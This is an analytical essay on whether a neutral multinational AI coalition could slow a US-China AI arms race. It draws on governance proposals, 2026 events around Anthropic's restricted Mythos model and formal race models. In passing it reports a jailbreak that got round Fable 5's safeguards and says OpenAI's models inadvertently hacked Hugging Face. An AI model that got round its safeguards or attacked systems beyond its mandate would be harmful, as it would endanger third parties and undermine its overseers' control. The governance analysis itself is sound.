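# Could a neutral AI coalition slow an arms race by making it less costly to fall behind?

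## The argument and the ideas behind it

In an arms race, each state builds up its weapons because its rival is doing so. Many American officials and technology executives now describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as such a race between the United States and China. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called in 2024 for a crash programme to acquire AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. The programme would be modelled on the one that built the first atomic bombs.

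A neutral AI coalition is a group of states sharing an AI capability that no rival controls and that the group does not use for one rival against another. A state that fell behind in an arms race could use the shared capability, so it would lose less by falling behind and have less reason to race hard. Many other proposals for slowing a race rely on treaties or threats to restrain the racers, rather than on reducing their motive to race.

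The idea appears in one sentence of Ho, Barnhart and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a survey of bodies that governments might create to manage AI. One of these is a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would buy or build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and give many countries access to it. Its main aims would be to spread the technology's benefits and support rules on its use. Ho and colleagues add, "more speculatively", that a "technologically empowered neutral coalition" might steady a race by "reducing the strategic consequences of one party falling behind". They do not explain how the coalition would do this or whether the racing states would belong to it.

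### Why a softer defeat might mean a slower race

Governments race because winning is valuable and losing is dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the country in second place could face annihilation if it went to war with a rival whose AI had made it militarily unassailable. A state's cost of falling behind is what it loses in security, wealth and freedom of action when a rival has much better AI. The stakes of the race are the winner's payoff minus the loser's.

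The higher the stakes of an arms race, the more reason a state has to skip safety work to save time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth −100, so the stakes are 200. Skipping six months of safety tests would raise its chance of winning by five percentage points, which is worth 10 (5% of 200). If the government puts the expected harm from skipping the tests at 7, it skips them. If a coalition gives any loser decent defences and good AI, losing is worth −20 instead, and winning is worth only 80 because the winner has fewer helpless states to coerce. The stakes fall to 100 and the same five points are worth 5, which is less than the expected harm of 7, so running the tests becomes the better choice.

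The calculation holds everything else fixed, including the rival's behaviour, so the idea needs proper models of races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives one such model. In its worked example, most of the pressure to hurry comes from the contest for the prize, though the racers are laboratories, not states.

The safety tests matter because racing states may accept dangers that they would otherwise refuse. Goldstein and Salib expect each side in a US-China race to spend less on keeping its AI under control, for fear of losing the lead. Rendall and colleagues quote the strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. Such officials would be reacting to the loser's payoff, which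 a coalition is meant to change.

A softer defeat could also make the state that is behind less likely to launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack made to stop a rival from becoming stronger, because it would have something to fall back on if it lost the race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that would justify a race also make it dangerous, because if superintelligence is worth racing for, a rival that understands this has reason to fight before it loses. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a computing project that looks harmless, but they think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at speed.

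Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, come closest to stating the whole argument. They write that sharing AI's benefits could make states less likely to race by "reducing the perceived costs of 'losing'", and that a state might do better by trusting an offer to share them and cutting its own AI programme than by entering a risky contest. The offer they describe would come mostly from the leading AI states and go to countries behind them, so it could keep new entrants out of the race but would do much less to ease tension between the two states in front.

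The word "perceived" also matters, because governments act on what they believe the stakes to be, and those beliefs may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all, and they point to Washington's loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. They still worry that talk of a race could push China into one. If they are right, a coalition would help partly by offering reassurance, and Beijing and Washington would have to believe that reassurance, as would the coalition's own members.

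### The security dilemma, decisive advantage and credible promises

The argument applies an older idea from international relations, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. One example in Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. German battleships alarmed Britain, which depended on the sea for food and trade. Britain built more of its own, which gave German planners a reason to keep building.

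In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states are more likely to escape this trap and cooperate when being exploited does them little harm and exploiting others gains them little. A neutral coalition is supposed to reduce both the harm and the gain. Jervis also thought the dilemma was milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Telling them apart is hard with AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles. One general-purpose model can also both repair software and break into it.

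The AI version of the dilemma is so sharp because of the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all others and keep doing so. For example, AI that could find and destroy all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers would leave the rival unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Whether such a lead is possible is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat, and others who think spies would soon erode any lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise find it "not obvious" that the winner would gain such an advantage.

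A coalition's value depends a good deal on how much power a lead in AI would give. If no lead can be decisive, the racers have less at stake than they fear, and a coalition has less to do beyond persuading them of this. If a lead can be overwhelming, the winner could overpower the coalition along with everyone else, unless the coalition's own AI was close behind. The proposal looks most useful between these extremes, where a lead would be dangerous but a well-equipped group of states could still reduce the danger.

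A simple promise from the leader may not be a credible commitment, meaning one that others believe because the leader will be unable or unwilling to break it later. In Goldstein and Salib's example, the United States and China could each promise to hand over their best model whenever they finished one, but nothing would stop either from secretly building a better model and sharing an inferior version. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise, since a state with a decisive advantage could break its word without consequences. If others already have a working system, they do not have to rely on the winner's later goodwill. This is the main advantage a coalition could have over a promise, and it disappears if the winner can switch the system off.

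### What a coalition might share

Proposals for sharing AI differ in what they would share, and each thing shared changes a different part of the stakes. The broadest division is between benefit sharing, which gives others the products or profits of AI, and power sharing, which gives them a say in how it is built and used.

Access to models is the most obvious thing to share. It would mostly protect a laggard's wealth and science, though it could also protect its armed forces if the terms allowed military use. Software is easy to share because one user's copy takes nothing away from another's, but running it takes computing power. Goldstein and Salib point out that a state with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model. A state can keep using a model after a quarrel if it holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,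 but not if it relies on someone else's servers.

Sharing models can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues warn that transferring technology may narrow the gap between leader and laggard so much that the laggard thinks it can win and joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Ho and colleagues worry that the systems most worth sharing are also the most dangerous to spread.

Defensive tools address fear more directly. Ho and colleagues suggest that a collaborative could use its AI to fix security holes in critical infrastructure and detect disinformation campaigns, and Dennis and colleagues add early warning of pandemics. Such tools would reduce the security losses from falling behind. They would also make winning less valuable, because a lead in cyberattack is worth less against well-defended targets. In a summary of the Dennis report, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge that sharing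 defensive applications probably carries fewer risks than some other kinds of sharing. But defensive and offensive uses are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues expect that any system strong enough to protect against dangerous AI would be built from a highly capable general model, and so would itself carry an exceptional risk of misuse.

Sharing profits through cash transfers, a global fund or shares in AI companies would make a country that falls behind less poor, but it would not change the military balance. A government that worries mainly about lost growth might settle for money. One that fears domination has little reason to, especially if the payments would come from the state it fears.

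A vote on development would have the widest effect, since it would change both sides' freedom of action. The winner could no longer decide alone what to build or how to use it, and the loser would keep some influence over a technology it did not lead in. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that developers race partly to secure some control over how a powerful system is first used, so designs that let several parties control one system should relieve some of the pressure to race. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI should do. Each may then prefer to build its own, which would restart the race. A vote would also need enforcement, which a state could evade with a secret second project.

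### Three tests of neutrality

A coalition can call itself neutral and still tilt towards one side. Three questions help to show whether it does.

Control of the capability lies with whoever can change the system, decide who uses it and turn it off. If one government can do these things alone, the other members have access only as long as that government allows it, whatever the founding treaty says. The same is true if the company running the system must obey one government's orders.

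A coalition's independence also depends on who supplies its chips, money and staff. It might own its models outright and still depend on one country for the machines that run them. Ho and colleagues note that the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain beneath it are concentrated in a small number of countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, states that plan around promised benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if a leading power then withdraws those benefits. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) similarly argues that when countries rely entirely on one power's AI for critical infrastructure, that power gains leverage over their strategic choices.

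The hardest of the three questions to answer in peacetime is whom the capability would serve in a conflict. It is also the one a frightened laggard cares about most. Sharing can be generous and still favor one side. Dennis and colleagues observe that the United States may see benefit sharing as a way to gather countries behind its own goals, including keeping AI resources from its adversaries. Members of such a group might be safer, but China would have no reason to feel safer. Even a rule made in good faith can have this effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that a collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for "non-peaceful" ends, which is a sensible safeguard against misuse. But someone must decide which states those are, and any state left out then faces a stronger group, so the coalition itself adds to the security dilemma.

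A coalition could pass these tests in two quite different ways. One is to admit both rivals, as Goldstein and Salib propose with a laboratory backed jointly by the United States and China. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, neither country could fall behind the other, so the arrangement would directly reduce the stakes that drive the main race. But it also requires the most cooperation from two governments that distrust each other, and either could leave. It offers no guarantees to third countries, which might face two dominant powers instead of one.

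The other option is to admit neither the United States nor China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a coalition of "bridge powers", states that have real AI talent and resources but cannot sustain frontier development alone. They would pool their efforts to reach the frontier and act as "trusted brokers". Excluding both superpowers makes control of the coalition easier to settle, but it makes chips and money harder to secure, because the members must find them without relying on either excluded power. The effect on the race is also less direct. Such a coalition would protect its own members, leaving the winner with fewer states to dominate. But it would do little about American fear of a Chinese lead, or Chinese fear of an American one, unless it was also ready to help whichever of the two fell behind. That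 might be neutral in principle, but the leading country would almost certainly see it as taking sides.

Few of these proposals set out to slow a race. The Oxford blueprint is about how bridge powers can build advanced AI and find a market for reliable systems. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the risk that billions of people, mostly outside rich countries, will miss out on the technology. Dennis and colleagues list a calmer race as one of four geopolitical motives, after chapters on economic growth and on countries' ability to shape their own technology. Goldstein and Salib are the exception, because their laboratory is meant to end the race. For most other designs, readers have to infer the effect on the loser's payoff from features chosen for sovereignty, safety or legitimacy. A feature that serves one of those goals well, such as a rule excluding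 untrusted states, can make the race worse.

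## What a lag costs a state: access to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026

A coalition to protect states that fall behind in AI is worth building only if falling behind would harm them. The events of 2026 offer a partial test of whether it would. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that it considered too good at finding security holes to sell to the public. For the rest of the year, Anthropic and the US government decided who could use it, and everyone else went without a capability they knew existed.

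### Who could use Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. That day, the software developer Willison (2026) described it as a general-purpose model similar to Anthropic's existing Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic said it was so good at security research that software makers needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break in), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

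Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to members of a programme it called Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners besides itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. JPMorganChase was the only bank, and the list included no government. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

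The programme soon spread abroad. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, and about 150 new organisations, including some in power, water and health care, were about to join from more than 15 countries. Anthropic looked for partners whose software would do catastrophic damage if an attack on it succeeded. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A country with no partners still benefited, because a repaired web browser is safer for everyone who installs the update. But software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, probably went unexamined. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the best cyber tools, while about 200 organisations were now in the programme.

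Access then narrowed abruptly. By mid-June Anthropic had two newer models: Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Fable 5, which it sold to the public with safeguards against dangerous uses. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the US and even if they worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. Officials gave no detailed reasons, but Anthropic understood that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It objected that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too.

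Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter of 26 June let Anthropic release it to "certain trusted partners". These were around 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted its controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had by then agreed to steps against misuse of Fable's cyber abilities, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

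The rules have since loosened for some users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply for the newest version through verification programmes. Prices start at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Few governments would find that expensive, but they would find it harder to pass an American company's vetting while American export controls could change again. OpenAI similarly restricts access. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first.

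The nineteen days from 12 June to 1 July matter most for anyone designing a coalition. Washington turned off two models worldwide with one letter. A group of states that had rented Fable 5 as its shared system would have lost it that evening, even if every member were an American ally. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so the group could still have used one of those.

### Feared harm and documented harm

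Outsiders feared a period in which attackers had models like Mythos and most defenders did not. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), leaps in AI were making middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity, although earlier crises suggested that these states would do better by working together. Some now hope to build their own models. Intelligence agencies warned in an unusual joint statement that the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In late August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter with a similar warning, expecting many attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat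 warning* (2026).

These are forecasts, and some of the forecasters had something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public that summer, and Anthropic sells the kind of security product that worried organisations would buy. The intelligence agencies had no such interest, but their warning was just as general.

The documented harm is smaller and of a different kind. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Both companies are based in the United States and the hack was accidental, so it is poor evidence of how a national lag harms a state. June's shutdown also harmed customers, but American customers lost the models too, so the harm came from depending on a single supplier rather than from being behind.

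The 10,000 flaws show how exposed the world's software was. A hostile state with Mythos could have done great damage by keeping such flaws to itself and exploiting them, though the flaws are not evidence that anyone suffered such damage. Access to a model also seems to be only part of what a state that has fallen behind needs. Anthropic says the slow part of the work is now checking, reporting and patching the flaws its model finds. A ministry that takes a year to install updates would therefore gain little from Mythos. It might even become less safe, because a published patch shows attackers where the hole was.

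### How far behind the followers are

The longer a lag lasts, the more it harms a state, from a nuisance after a few weeks to possible helplessness after a decade. On 2 June Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That would make the lag about 8 to 14 months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April.

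Anthropic did not separate Chinese companies from American ones in this forecast. OpenAI was likely to be among the first to catch up, so Chinese companies could take longer than the lower figure suggests. Anthropic also gave no separate date for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That date matters to a lagging government because once a Mythos-class model is available for download, the government can keep it for good, but every criminal group can have it too. Anthropic warned of a similar risk, that other companies might release such models without safeguards against misuse.

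Anthropic's own test results suggest that restricted abilities spread quickly to more widely available models, though the company is not an impartial judge of how long its lead will last. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations. The model scored 78.3% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells much more widely, scored 81.3% with its safeguards removed. Opus 5.5 also led on a second cybersecurity test, by 67.6% to 61.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 scored higher still, at 89.6% and 76.3% on the two tests.

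Even a short lag therefore leaves a state in danger for as long as it stays behind. A state that stays nine months behind reaches each level of capability nine months late, and by then the leader has something better. Its hospitals and power grid are always nine months behind the best defences, and this gap is more dangerous whenever a new model brings a large jump in attacking ability. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a rival can do in nine months that the state cannot later undo.

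### Who heard first about weak encryption

Foreign organisations could apply to use Mythos, but no outsider could have known to ask for the information that AI companies were giving the US government. This sharing had gone on for months before the public learned of it in December.

The information concerned encryption, which scrambles data using mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, private talks between the frontier companies and the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing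 power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

On 2 December the NSA publicly told operators of American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA and two other US bodies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Britain had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse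 would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had found the weakness and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

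The US government knew first and the British government some time later. Most of the world heard on 2 December, without the details. Some companies knew before most governments did. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. Prince advised readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used kinds of encryption.

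In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published similar work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers developed with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm. If that pattern holds, outsiders will hear about discoveries later when their own systems are affected.

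Hearing late harms a state in several ways. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to read once they can. A state that catches up later cannot make those messages secret again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign ministry needs four years to replace its encryption and that a rival will be able to break the old encryption in five. If the ministry hears now, it finishes a year before the break, and the rival can eventually read four years of stored messages. If it hears eighteen months later, the rival can read five and a half years of messages, including the last six months almost as the ministry sends them.

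Governments also buy equipment that they keep for years. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A state that signs a large contract in the months before it learns of a weakness may have to replace the equipment early or keep using it with the weakness unfixed.

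A third disadvantage is harder to measure. The NSA, which heard first, has the job of reading foreign communications, and it could in principle use such a weakness against states that did not yet know about it. Nothing published suggests that it has done so, but a government worried about American power would have to consider the possibility and has no way to check.

States that learn of a weakness late often get few details, which makes it hard to judge how fast to act. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have brought forward their own switch to replacement standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. American and British authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). An outsider cannot tell whether the companies are being cautious or the governments slow. The choice looked even harder because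 Anthropic had just published a separate result about the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. The result did not provide a practical way to break them, but it made Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics in the long run. The two companies say that the secret weaknesses do not affect those standards.

Hearing the news second seems to have done little harm to Britain, at least. Whitehouse said that there was no immediate threat, that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that the official timetable had not changed. Post-quantum encryption is also public, and a state can adopt it without a frontier model. In this case, most of the protection a lagging state needs comes from a timely warning and engineers to act on it, and a coalition could supply both fairly cheaply.

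A coalition with a frontier model of its own might have found the weaknesses itself, as two companies did separately. It would then have had to decide whom to tell. If it told every government, some would use the knowledge to attack. If it told only its members, it would be doing to everyone else what Washington had just done. Giving both superpowers the same warning at the same time would be neutral between them, but either might exploit the weaknesses before smaller states had finished replacing their encryption.

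### Whether a lead is ever decisive

A state can survive the kind of losses seen so far. Supporters of racing fear much worse, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their reasoning before criticising it. The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Large groups of such systems could do most or all human labour, which would greatly speed up economic growth and invention. A state with a far better economy and technology could then build far better armed forces and so gain a decisive strategic advantage.

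Many supporters add that AI will increasingly do AI research, so each advance will bring the next one sooner. If so, measuring a lag in months is misleading. If research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. Mythos is a small example of how much a lead can matter. If a government had built it in secret and not disclosed the flaws it found, that government would have had possible ways into every major operating system and browser, and its rivals might not have known they were behind.

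Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain such an advantage. Without it, they point out, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the winner cannot dominate the other nations, "at least jointly", and they may catch up in time. The word "race" would also hardly fit, because a race needs a finishing line. They note that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, although every government wants more of it.

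The qualification "at least jointly" matters for a coalition. A leader might well be able to overpower any one of twenty lagging states, but not all twenty if they act together. The coalition would then be part of the reason the lead was not decisive.

The events of 2026 mildly support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Two companies independently made similar discoveries in cryptography, which suggests that one laboratory cannot keep such knowledge to itself for long. But both companies are American and reported to the same government, so the discoveries provide little evidence about how far one state would lag behind another. The leaders also behaved unusually well. Anthropic used Mythos to repair flaws in other people's software, whereas a state bent on domination would have exploited them.

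The two authors also use a small table of payoffs for two states to describe the race as its supporters see it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, although both would be better off if both held back. Now suppose falling behind is survivable, or a coalition makes it so, and the state left behind gets 2.5 instead of 0. A state then does better to hold back if its rival races, because 2.5 beats 2, but it still does better to race if its rival holds back, because 4 beats 3. A coalition that only protects losers would therefore leave each state hoping to be the only one racing. To remove that temptation too, the coalition would have to bring the winner's payoff below 3, for example by making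 other countries so hard to coerce that a lead gives little advantage.

If lags are short and survivable, simple measures could prevent much of the harm they cause. Coalition members could agree to warn one another of serious flaws, share patches and help slower states install them. These measures would do almost nothing against a decisive lead, and a leader close to gaining one would have strong reason to stop a coalition from building AI nearly as good as its own.

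The 2026 record looks more like a series of short lags, some of which do damage that a state cannot repair by catching up. A coalition might therefore do quite well with a model several months behind the best one, so long as its members held the weights themselves. Such a model could probably find many of the same flaws as the best one before most attackers did, and an order like the one of 12 June could not cut off the members' access to it.

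## What models of technology races predict when losing costs less

Nobody has yet made losing an AI race less damaging, so the case for doing so rests partly on formal models. Economists often treat a race as a contest in which spending more raises the chance of winning but never guarantees it. In an example with invented numbers, two states each decide how much to spend, and a state's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A state that spends 6 against a rival's 4 therefore wins 60% of the time. The winner receives a payoff W, the loser receives L, and neither gets its spending back.

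Suppose a state spends x and its rival spends y. The state's expected payoff is L + (W − L) × x/(x + y) − x, which is the loser's payoff, plus the stakes multiplied by the state's chance of winning, minus what it spends. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)². It keeps spending until the last unit is worth what it costs, which happens when (W − L) × y/(x + y)² = 1. The rivals are alike, so they spend the same amount. Setting y = x gives (W − L)/(4x) = 1, so each state spends (W − L)/4, a quarter of the stakes.

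| Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff | Stakes | Each state spends | Average result for each, after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 20 | 5 | −5 |
| 10 | −2 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | −2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Only the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs affects how hard the states race, so lowering the winner's payoff slows them just as much as raising the loser's by the same amount. But the states would prefer the second change. Raising the loser's payoff from −10 to −2 leaves each state better off by 6 on average. Then cutting the winner's payoff from 10 to 6 leaves each worse off by 1 on average, because it saves 1 in spending but reduces expected winnings by 2. The states might therefore be quite willing to cooperate with a coalition that protects losers, but not if it also tries to reduce the winner's payoff.

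The contest model supports the coalition idea more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table does. In the contest, each state chooses how hard to race, so any cut in the stakes slows it a little. In the table, a state can only race or hold back, and each still hopes to be the only one racing even when the loser is protected.

But a coalition that builds its own frontier AI may count as a third racer. In the same calculation, three equal racers each spend two ninths of the stakes, for a total of two thirds, while two racers spend half in total. Adding the coalition therefore lowers total spending only if it also cuts the stakes by more than a quarter. With stakes of 20, two racers spend 10 in total. If the coalition enters, the total rises to 13.3 if the stakes stay at 20, remains 10 if they fall to 15, and drops to 8 if they fall to 12.

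The two original rivals slow down in all these cases, spending 4.4 each even at stakes of 20, because extra spending adds less to a state's chance of winning when it faces two opponents. So the catch is serious only if the coalition's own project is about as dangerous as theirs. The calculation also assumes that each state would mind a coalition victory as much as its rival's. If the coalition were neutral enough that neither state feared it much, both would spend even less.

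### Safety and "enmity"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds accidents to the contest, and several later models build on it. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

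A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there is no disaster, the difference between winning and losing is 1 − (1 − e) = e. Enmity in this model is therefore what a coalition would try to reduce, even if the teams do not hate each other.

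Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by seε/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(ne). Safety cannot exceed 1, so the equilibrium, at which no team wants to change its choice, is the smaller of 1 and µ/(ne).

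With µ set to 1, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Two teams: safety level | Two teams: disaster risk | Three teams: safety level | Three teams: disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.67 | 33% |

If a coalition halves the enmity between two racers and builds nothing itself, the danger disappears. If it also joins as a third team, a 33% risk remains. To do any good as a third team, it must cut enmity by more than a third, compared with a quarter in the spending contest. But if the coalition's members would otherwise have raced separately, forming it reduces the number of teams. Three middle powers that pool their projects reduce five teams to three, which at full enmity raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.33. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects, and also sharing technology to build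 trust.

How much this matters depends on µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Once µ reaches ne, every team chooses complete safety, so a coalition can't make them any safer. When µ is close to zero, cutting corners decides the race and teams take almost no precautions.

In this model, risk rises as teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give zero risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that knows a rival is just behind it. Halving enmity lowers the last two figures to 19% and 23%.

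These results assume that the first AI ends the race and that only the winner's precautions matter. Armstrong and colleagues also consider enmity only up to 1. A government that really meant "Better dead than Red" would have an enmity above 1, since it would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study companies that promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. The promise shrinks the prize and makes losing less risky. In theory, early promises can guarantee full safety and still leave every company better off on average, assuming the winner pays what it promised.

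### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a team slightly behind often finishes first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add that luck to a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. This is separate from a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns how much the winner can do afterwards. Suppose two states are equally capable and one cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning is about 52% at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20.

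More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win the race. The atomic bomb is one example given for the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra effort would achieve. Physicists were still publishing important results on fission in open journals. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible soon, and spending rose sharply while caution declined. The example fits the model, but the war alone gave governments enough reason to hurry.

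In this model, greater enmity either lowers safety or leaves it unchanged, whatever the states know about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high: the states may be old rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would threaten a state's security. A coalition could reduce the threat to security even if the rivalry continued. It would have to reduce that threat a lot, however, because in a very decisive race the danger can reach its maximum while enmity is still fairly low.

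They also find that public knowledge of capabilities can make the race safer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found it harmful at high enmity. It reduces the danger when it shows that the states are far apart, because the one behind stops gambling, but increases it when it shows that they are close. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

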